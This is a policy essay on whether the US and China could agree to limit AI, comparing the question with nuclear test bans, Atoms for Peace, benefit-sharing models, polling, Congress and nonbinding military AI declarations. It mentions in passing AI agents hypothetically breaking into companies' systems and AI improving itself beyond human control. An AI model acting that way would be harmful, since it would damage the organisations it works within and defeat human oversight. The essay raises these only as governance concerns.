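Campaigners against nuclear tests had an easier argument, because the tests were harming people. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. In November 1961, after the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in testing, tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest.

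Protest alone did not produce a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a complete test ban since 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept three. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both leaders, and in July 1963 they agreed to leave underground tests out. Negotiators needed less than two weeks to write a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

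The Senate's consent was still doubtful. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped organise the campaign for the treaty, recalled that letters to Congress at first ran about fifteen to one against it. President Kennedy worked with a citizens' committee to change that, and by September a poll put support at about 80%. He also won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an extensive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

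Kennedy made his promises to the military to secure ratification. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of how presidents get arms treaties approved, explains how a dovish president can escape domestic opposition by making deals with other elites. A president with a reputation as a hawk may need fewer such deals, which is the usual explanation of why Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could open relations with China. By that logic, if Trump wanted an AI treaty, he could probably get it through the Senate more easily than a president who had campaigned for one.

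The 1963 test ban treaty was a real binding limit, and it largely ended fallout from American tests. But it allowed underground testing, and well over half of all American nuclear tests took place underground after the treaty. It did little to slow the arms race. The protests also shrank once the danger to milk and children had gone, which reduced the pressure for a complete ban. Public pressure over AI could have a similar result. Voters alarmed by AI agents that broke into companies' systems might be satisfied with strict testing rules, even if the laboratories went on building more capable agents.

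### The Senate's refusal in 1999

In 1996, President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty suited the United States unusually well because the country had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, about as many as all other countries combined, and its laboratories had the computers to study old weapons without exploding them. A ban would have made it hard for China, with about 45 tests, to catch up.

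Republican leaders in the Senate held up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for two years, then scheduled a vote on short notice in October 1999, with only a few days of hearings. Opponents argued that very small tests could not be detected and that American weapons might become unreliable without testing. When defeat became clear, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but postponement needed unanimous consent and a few opponents refused. The treaty failed on 13 October by 48 votes to 51, with only four Republicans in favor.

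When the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, polls that year had found around 80% of Americans in favour of a test ban, as in 1963. But the 1963 campaign could point to fallout, whereas American tests had stopped in 1992, so voters had little to fear. A senator could vote against the treaty without expecting much trouble at home. The defeat shows that a limit can protect the leader's advantage, have the support of most voters, and still fall well short of the two-thirds Senate vote needed for ratification.

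American nuclear testing had already stopped through legislation. In 1992 Congress ordered a nine-month pause as part of a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush disliked the pause but signed the bill, partly because it also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas. Later presidents kept extending the pause. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions.

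An ordinary law therefore did more to stop American tests than the failed treaty did, but it was a weaker promise to other countries. The United States has no ratified obligation to them under the treaty, which cannot take effect without American ratification. Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification in 2023.

### What Americans would give up for AI safety

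American support for limits on AI depends a good deal on what pollsters ask people to give up. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a national sample in September about slowing development. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI, asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* (2024) covers an earlier survey by the same group, one of the few to ask about decisive advantage. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a September poll for Politico, gives separate figures for Trump voters.

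| Choice offered | Poll | For the limit | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 86% | 9% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 78% | 8% |
| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 63% | 17% |
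| Coordinating safety standards with allies | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 55% | 26% |
| Using the American lead to stop every country building powerful AI, or racing for a decisive advantage over China | TIME, 2024 | 50% | 23% |
| Pausing more powerful systems, or continuing (Trump voters only) | Irtafax, 2026 | 44% | 40% |

The samples differ, so the exact gaps between rows mean little, but support is highest for rules on companies at home and lower when the question involves other countries or a complete stop. Support for the same temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when the AI Policy Institute offered voters mandatory standards as the alternative. Most of the ban's original supporters seem to have been objecting to a lack of rules.

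Mentioning China weakens support for restraint without removing it. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but gives no percentages. According to Goddard's (2026) summary of the Politico poll in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should stay ahead of other countries even if that meant taking risks. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, the share of people who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after they considered the threat of China leading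 the world in AI.

Many Americans want to slow AI development but also stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI development but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A Quinnipiac poll found similar views. According to El Balad's Arabic report on that poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 81% put safety ahead of staying in front, but 69% also called it important to compete with China. The report says 14% wanted to continue at the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up.

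These answers conflict if the United States slows down alone. They are much more compatible under a reciprocal agreement, which would slow China too, and most compatible under one that preserved the American lead. As reported, none of these polls asked about a treaty capping both American and Chinese AI, so support for one can only be inferred.

The closest poll question concerned weapons. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults who read arguments from both sides before answering. Most found it convincing that banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, could give an advantage to enemies who used them. Still, 74%, down from 81% in 2024, favoured a treaty banning such weapons and an international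 agency to enforce it, with almost no difference between the parties.

That is strong support for a binding limit, and implicitly for some kind of verification. But banning a weapon that few voters expect to benefit from is easier than capping a technology that many use at work. And in 1999, about the same share of the public supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected.

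Party division could be less of an obstacle to a treaty on AI than it was to the test ban. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found opinion on AI much less divided by party than opinion on immigration, inflation or the economy. If that lasted, senators of both parties could vote for a limit without offending their own voters. But the Los Angeles Times reports some division already, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI is developing too fast.

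### "Pacing the Frontier"

The closest equivalent to the atomic scientists' campaign began on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list of signatories made that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them with names withheld (akrolsmir, 2026), and Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

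The signatories of the open letter from frontier lab employees warned that AI could soon improve itself faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask for a slowdown or a treaty. This careful wording probably explains how both executives and their critics could sign the letter, but it also means that a senator could agree with all of it and still vote against every limit.

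The signatories, like the atomic scientists, were insiders who could describe the danger with authority. But they still worked for the companies that were racing, whereas many of the atomic scientists had returned to universities. That may make them less persuasive, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Their companies were also divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his own chief scientist signed.

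Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no company can risk slowing down alone. Putnam's theory suggests that a reciprocal limit could therefore win support from companies that would lobby against an American law. A company that fights a domestic rule because it would help foreign competitors has less reason to fight the same rule in a treaty that also restricts those competitors.

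In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to coordinate a slower pace themselves. States cannot make treaties with China, so the lawmakers could do little more than make this request.

### Congress after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*, by Murray and Miranda, reports that the day after the vote the Associated Press gave them 237 House seats and, with allied independents, 54 Senate seats. If all 54 supported an AI treaty and every senator voted, the treaty would still need 13 Republican votes, and the test-ban treaty got four. The Senate can vote only on a treaty the president submits, and Trump opposes international regulation of AI.

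Congress could also act through hearings and legislation. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings on AI incidents from early 2027 and lists proposals for compulsory safety standards, outside audits before a model's release and liability for developers. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so six Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and the Democrats won 53 fewer House seats than that. Passing a safety law over the president's objection would be harder than approving a treaty he wanted.

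The most promising route is to attach a limit, as Congress did in 1992, to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence authorisation. The National Law Review also lists chip export controls among the measures most likely to pass. These controls would preserve the American lead without restricting what American companies build.

If a future president reached an agreement, Congress could approve it by joint resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house rather than two-thirds of the Senate. Both houses did this in 1972 for a five-year limit on American and Soviet missile launchers. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who thought the terms too generous to Moscow, reduced the scope for later agreements by adding an amendment that urged the president not to accept a future treaty leaving the United States with fewer strategic forces than the Soviet Union. An AI agreement approved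 in this way might come with a similar demand that the United States stay ahead.

Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent money on the midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, an Anthropic-backed group that wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. It also helped defeat the candidate who wrote New York's AI safety law in a primary.

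Neither group lobbies much for binding international limits. Even Amodei, who helps to fund Public First, opposes a halt and wants to stay ahead of China. The argument in Congress is therefore mostly about how strictly to regulate American companies, and few of the people funding either side want to cap what those companies can build.

It is also uncertain how much AI affected the result. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the elections as a rejection of the AI industry, and NBC's exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Murray and Miranda put more weight on prices and the war with Iran. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, points out that AI was most directly on the ballot in local measures about data centres,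 many of them in Ohio. People who object to a data centre near their homes may not mind it being built abroad, so their votes are weak evidence of support for a treaty.

### Pressure without a vote in China

Chinese voters cannot reject a treaty or elect a government that would sign one. The Communist Party controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies treaties, so the leadership can ratify any agreement it wants.

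The Chinese government still pays attention to public discontent. After protests against the strict Covid rules spread to several cities in November 2022, it dropped most of the rules within weeks, although they were also failing and hurting the economy. Comparable anger over AI seems most likely to come from lost jobs, which Beijing could address with domestic measures. There is little sign of public demand for limits on development. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though such online samples overrepresent educated people in cities.

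Scientists probably have more influence on China's leaders than the public does. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Western colleagues called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. It is hard to tell from outside how much such advice affects the leaders.

A government that faces no real ratification vote also can't credibly use the risk of rejection as a bargaining tool. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and for years its officials have said that the legislature is still considering it. Foreign governments have little reason to believe that the legislature is the obstacle. An American negotiator who says that the Senate will refuse a treaty can point to its rejection of the test ban in 1999.

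China has no independent legislature or court that would hold Beijing to an agreement. This makes a Chinese promise easier to ratify, but American senators are less likely to accept it. In the New Majority survey, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

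## Can sharing benefits take the place of self-restraint?

A leading state that will not limit itself, or whose legislature would not let it, can still offer other states access to a technology's peaceful uses and ask them in return not to build the dangerous version. Giving such access is called benefit sharing. The United States made the best-known offer of this kind in 1953, when it had lost its atomic monopoly but was still far ahead of the Soviet Union.

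### The bank that Eisenhower proposed

Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly in *Atoms for Peace* that the United States had set off 42 nuclear test explosions since July 1945. Its stockpile was growing daily and already had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells used in the Second World War. He also admitted that the American monopoly had ended years earlier and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually share the knowledge.

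Eisenhower proposed that the governments with atomic programmes contribute uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and generating electricity in countries short of power. He did not ask anyone to stop making bombs. The first contributions would be small, and the plan could begin without worldwide inspection, the issue over which the 1946 talks had failed.

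Eisenhower hoped that the bank would also begin to shrink the world's atomic stockpiles, but he did not expect the United States to lose its lead as a result. Two days after the speech he wrote in his diary that the country could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. For example, if one side has material for 1,000 bombs and the other for 100, and they give up enough for 60 and 20, the larger side's advantage rises from ten to one to almost twelve to one.

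Moscow first replied that the two countries could go on making bombs with the rest of their material, and asked for a promise never to use atomic weapons. In 1954 Molotov also warned the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that spreading power reactors would spread material for bombs too, because the reactors produce plutonium.

### Reactors first, then an agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented this until August 1954, when Congress replaced it with a law that allowed exchanges of industrial information under agreements with individual countries. Without waiting for the agency to be set up, the United States offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000, and supplied fuel and training to countries that promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. It had agreements with 39 nations, according to a statement that an American delegate apparently made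 at the 1956 conference on the agency's statute. The statement is in an archive kept by the human rights group ICAAD.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, with the Soviet Union as a member. The year before, Eisenhower (1956), in *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*, had still described its purpose as receiving joint contributions from materials "stockpiled for war". The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about 200 simple bombs if fully enriched. But countries that wanted fuel mostly kept getting it directly from Washington or Moscow. The IAEA's fuel bank never became important, and the agency became an adviser and inspector instead.

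The American arsenal grew from about 1,000 warheads when Eisenhower took office in January 1953 to about 5,500 when the IAEA opened and nearly 20,000 when he left office in 1961. In 1958 alone the United States added about 1,800 warheads, nine times as many as it could have made from all the material it offered to the bank.

### Why a leader likes this bargain

Atoms for Peace required almost no military sacrifice from the United States, since a country with a research reactor was no threat to the American lead. The programme also won friends when Washington and Moscow were competing for the loyalty of newly independent states, and it gave American companies customers for reactors.

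Recipients also became dependent, because a reactor needs fuel for decades and in the 1950s few countries could make it. Washington later used this dependence as leverage. In 1963 it had agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but a 1978 law made exports conditional on the recipient opening all its nuclear plants to inspection. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. Such leverage works only as long as no other supplier steps in.

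Under its statute, the IAEA inspected only the projects it assisted and any others that states placed under its inspection, so a country that needed no help could avoid inspectors. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, complained about this at the 1956 conference. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required inspections for its members without the bomb, but not for the nuclear states.

### Did it stop the bomb spreading?

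The inspections are the programme's clearest achievement. Before 1953 no international body had the right to enter nuclear plants, and the IAEA acquired that right partly because countries wanted the help that came with it. The inspectors have had mixed success. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had understated how much plutonium it had produced. But they did not discover Iraq's secret enrichment programme until 1991, after the Gulf War, even though some of it was at a site they had been visiting regularly.

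India's nuclear test of May 1974 did most to discredit the idea that civilian help is harmless. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water, and American laboratories had trained more than a thousand Indian scientists. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes but had accepted no inspections of it, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

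In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether India was typical by analysing more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors seemed to have this effect.

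Other researchers interpret the record differently. Matthew Kroenig, writing the same year, blamed help with the hardest steps, such as enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. He thought such programmes make a secret weapons effort easier to notice and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor.

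Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, defend the bargain while accepting part of Fuhrmann's case. They note his finding that countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that after India's test most major suppliers helped only countries that had joined non-proliferation agreements, and that this policy persuaded some countries to join. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

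The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nuclear help gave countries some of the means to build a bomb, and the conditions that suppliers later attached gave them a reason not to. India took advantage of the weak conditions and eager supplier in the early years of Atoms for Peace. It is hard to say how much the later conditions did to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because many of the countries that could have built a bomb also had an American or Soviet ally to protect them.

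### Paying a rival not to race

Most countries that accepted American reactors were never going to compete with the United States, but the follower in AI already does. Stafford and Trager use a formal model to ask whether sharing could persuade such a rival to stop competing.

In their model, two states race towards a breakthrough called transformative AI. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce an ordinary discovery, which is useful at once, or the breakthrough, and nobody knows in advance which discovery will be the breakthrough. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. The first state to reach the breakthrough gets a lasting reward, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

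Under the bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader accepts no limit. It keeps working towards the breakthrough and is now certain to reach it first.

One of their numerical examples shows where the mutual gain comes from. A discovery is worth 0.9 per round to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state once both have it, so sharing only moves 0.45 from the leader to the follower. But the follower saves the 1 per round it would have spent on research, and both states avoid the accidents it would have caused, which would have lost each of them an average of 0.25 per round. Reaching the breakthrough first is worth 1 per round, and coming second means a loss of 4.

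With these values the bargain works only if the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader is too confident to share anything. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on several conditions:

- Discoveries must come fairly quickly, but each must be unlikely to be the breakthrough, so that both sides expect the deal to last. In the example the leader has a 4% chance of reaching the breakthrough in each round, which means 25 rounds on average.
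- Ordinary discoveries must be moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up anyway. If they are worth too much, no distance makes a deal possible.
- The breakthrough must matter a great deal. When Stafford and Trager cut the cost of coming second from 4 to 1, the follower would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to offer one.

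Sharing knowledge can work where paying money fails. If the leader pays the follower to stay out, the gap grows until the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the money at the start, unless discoveries come so slowly that the payments would last a long time. Under the sharing bargain, the follower stays a fixed distance behind and can always return to the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

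The deal can hold without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager found values for which it held even though the leader could not see whether the follower was doing research in secret, and others for which it held even though the follower could not see the leader's discoveries. They did not test both conditions together.

### When sharing makes a race more dangerous

A related model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, contains no sharing bargain, but it shows what could go wrong with one. Each of two states divides its effort between speed and safety, and knows how capable the other is. In the extreme case where the faster state always wins, the leader, which wins, avoids disaster with probability

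gap ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The gap is the leader's advantage in capability, measured so that full safety costs one unit of speed. Enmity, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much a state loses if its rival wins instead. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is 50%. If it gives away enough technology to halve the gap and the follower races anyway, that chance falls to 25%, because the leader cuts corners to stay in front. Stafford and Trager's bargain guards against this by holding the gap constant, but only as long as the deal survives.

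Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty differently. In their account, everyone knows that most countries are far behind the nuclear powers, so those countries would gain little by racing, with or without help. They still recommend technology sharing, citing Stafford and Trager, as a way to keep a follower out of a race it is likely to lose. Both explanations suggest that sharing works best on countries that pose little threat, or at least no immediate one.

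China fits these conditions badly. Its companies are roughly seven months behind, and ordinary AI is already so useful to them that they would probably keep developing it however far they fell behind. The payoffs from Aarne and Petrie, used earlier, also suggest that a deal would be difficult. With a 20% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.27 to the follower. If the follower dropped out, the value to the leader would rise by the same amount, from 1.08 to 1.35, so the leader would have to give up its entire gain to compensate the follower. Both can gain from a deal only if the follower's exit makes the leader's own work safer, or if what the leader shares is worth more to the follower than the leader loses by sharing it. If the chance of catastrophe fell from 10% to 5%, the leader would gain about 0.35, enough to give the follower 0.27 and keep a little.

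### Proposals for AI

Several writers have adapted the nuclear model to AI, and some of their proposals would require more of the leader than Eisenhower's did. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), named after Eisenhower's speech, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The regulation would restrain American companies, though not the American state.

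Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency that would spread access to AI and check safeguards. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. He thinks this could work better than the nuclear version because the supply chain is more concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while six to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

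The same concentration makes Belfield's scheme weak as a limit on the leader. The threat of losing access to chips is a strong incentive for a country that imports them, but the United States designs most of them and has a large say over who may buy them, so it would join his agency only if it wanted to. He envisions agreements with adversaries only as the last phase of a separate plan, a joint American and allied project to build the most advanced systems.

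American policy advice has been more openly about dependence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025), recommended supporting useful AI applications abroad to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute" (other countries' wish for their own large-scale computing power). It also wanted safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States while hosting American data centres.

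### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main offer is Pax Silica, a group that coordinates the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, told the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that it rests on the fact that American "security is inseparable from our technological edge". Membership grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity in June.

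On 15 November 2026, ten participants, including Britain, India and Qatar, signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agreed to protect both sensitive technologies whose theft would give a hostile state a military or economic advantage and infrastructure such as ports, power and data networks. They plan working groups on AI adoption and supply security, among other subjects. The declaration's aims include "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but it guarantees no country any particular chip or model and sets no limit on what the United States may build.

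Pax Silica is therefore a narrower bargain than Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower invited the Soviet Union to take part, and the IAEA was open to both blocs. Pax Silica brings together countries that make useful parts of the supply chain and asks them to guard it, while the follower stays outside. VOA (2026) recounts that when reporters asked about the declaration, China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The State Department had said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any country.

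Sharing of this kind may strengthen the American lead by keeping allies' chips, money and talent on the American side. But it gives China no reason to slow down, and it may convince Chinese leaders that they need their own supply of everything. If the United States treated Pax Silica as a substitute for limits on itself, it would deal with proliferation among its allies but leave its race with China unchanged.

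### Access the leader can withdraw

How much a partner can rely on shared AI depends on how it is shared. A country that buys a reactor keeps it even if the supplier later regrets the sale, and trained engineers remember what they learned. But most users of advanced AI send requests over the internet to a model on the provider's computers, so the provider or its government can cut off their access at once.

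In Stafford and Trager's terms, access of this kind is more like a payment than shared knowledge. It makes the recipient richer but no better able to build its own model, so the leader risks little by cutting it off. Their argument about why payments fail applies here, because a capable follower should expect the benefits to end once it has fallen too far behind to compete. A small country has no prospect of competing, so it may accept anyway. Publishing a model's weights is much closer to sharing knowledge, but the leader permanently loses control of the model.

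The terms of access to chips have already proved unstable. In its last days the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. By May 2025 the new administration intended to replace the rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and it dropped the rule just before it was due to take effect. Governments that had spent four months planning around their assigned group had to start again, in separate negotiations with Washington.

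A leader could still share its knowledge of how to test and control AI with its rival at little risk to its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more its outcome depends on the loser's safety as well as the winner's, so even an American government that expects to win would benefit if Chinese laboratories were careful. Days before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out how to share methods of testing advanced systems and how to warn each other of safety problems, VOA reported. The emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet working.

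## Why do leading military powers prefer declarations that do not bind?

Two governments can share test methods or open an emergency channel without a treaty, and the United States and China have so far agreed only to AI measures that need no treaty. The latest agreement came when President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

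Governments with strong armed forces have dealt with military AI mostly through nonbinding declarations. Many of their reasons would apply to any agreement, and political scientists described them long before governments were discussing AI.

### What informality saves

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson started from the fact that nobody can reliably enforce a treaty or an informal agreement against a great power. The main difference, in his account, is that a government stakes more of its reputation on keeping a treaty it has ratified. Governments choose informal agreements when they want to stake less, are in a hurry, want to keep the terms quiet, expect to change them, or doubt that their legislature would approve.

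The Cuban missile crisis shows the value of secrecy. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, but that the United States could not say so publicly. When the ambassador brought a letter describing the deal, Kennedy gave it back. The United States removed the missiles by the following spring. A treaty would have revealed to Turkey, an ally, that the United States had traded the missiles away.

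Informal arrangements can also be quick. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush, worried about the safety of Soviet weapons as the country fell apart, announced that the United States would scrap its short-range land-based nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. The treaty on long-range weapons they had signed that July took nine years to negotiate.

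A state can easily abandon limits that do not bind it, as the United States did with the SALT II agreement of 1979. The agreement capped American and Soviet missiles and bombers, but the Senate never voted on it, and both governments only said they would keep to its limits. President Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, did so until late 1986, when the United States exceeded one ceiling by equipping one more bomber to carry cruise missiles. He did not have to give notice, because the United States had no legal duty to comply.

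Flexibility may matter more for AI than it did for missiles. If the computation needed to reach a given ability really falls by two-thirds each year, a binding limit on training computation could be out of date before legislatures ratified it. Officials could adjust a non-binding limit at their next meeting, but the leading state could then press to raise it whenever its own laboratories came close to it.

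In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal rated agreements on three scales: how far the parties are legally obliged, how precise the rules are, and how much authority the parties give to a third party such as a court or an inspectorate. They expected states to choose softer arrangements when a rule would intrude on their sovereignty, above all in national security, and when nobody could foresee its consequences. Soft law also makes compromise easier between states of very different power.

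Military AI fits that description closely. But Abbott and Snidal also expected states to want hard law where cheating brings large gains and is difficult to detect, which is true of military AI too. We therefore can't use their theory to predict which form governments will choose until we ask what each state would give up. A state with advanced weapons gives up a good deal under a binding rule and may feel safe without its rivals' promises, while a state without them gives up almost nothing and gains some protection.

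### When declarations become law

Defenders of declarations reply that they often lead to treaties. In the autumn of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union each said that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the UN General Assembly welcomed this in a resolution that created no legal duty. Just over three years later, both signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids putting such weapons in orbit. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none. By then the rule had been in use for three years, and neither side much wanted the weapons, since a bomb in orbit is harder to aim and control than a missile on the ground.

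The 1991 American and Soviet promises to cut short-range nuclear weapons never became law, but they led the United States to dismantle thousands of warheads. The two sides never agreed on inspections or a common count. Russia later came to rely on these weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces. Outside estimates now put its stockpile at 1,000 to 2,000, compared with about 200 for the United States. American officials have accused Russia of breaking some of its promises, which is hard to prove without an agreed count.

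The ban on bombs in orbit became law at a time when both governments would have kept bombs out of orbit anyway, whereas Russia's promise no longer matched its interests. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a declaration may become law quite easily if the leading state does not have to give up anything it values. A cap on its most capable AI would require such a sacrifice.

A modest declaration could also remove the pressure for anything stronger. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader that has an 80% chance of winning and values winning at 1.5 joins an equal treaty if the chance of catastrophe is above 17%. At 20%, racing is worth 0.96 to the leader and the treaty is worth 1, so it signs. If a hotline and a few shared promises cut the chance of catastrophe to 15% without slowing anyone down, racing is worth 1.02 and the leader stays out. The follower then gets about 0.26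 instead of 1.

This is a poor argument against hotlines when the leader would refuse the treaty anyway, as the United States now does, but it means a declaration can replace a treaty as well as lead to one.

### Who signed what on military AI

The main international forum on military AI outside the UN is a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in February 2023. The United States used the first summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised version that November. States that endorse it say that their use of military AI should comply with international law, that senior officials should oversee the most consequential systems, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

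| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Yes, as its author | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

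Russia has endorsed none of these declarations. The Political Declaration required little change from the United States, because the Pentagon already had similar rules. Its February draft said states should keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version other states endorsed in November left this out.

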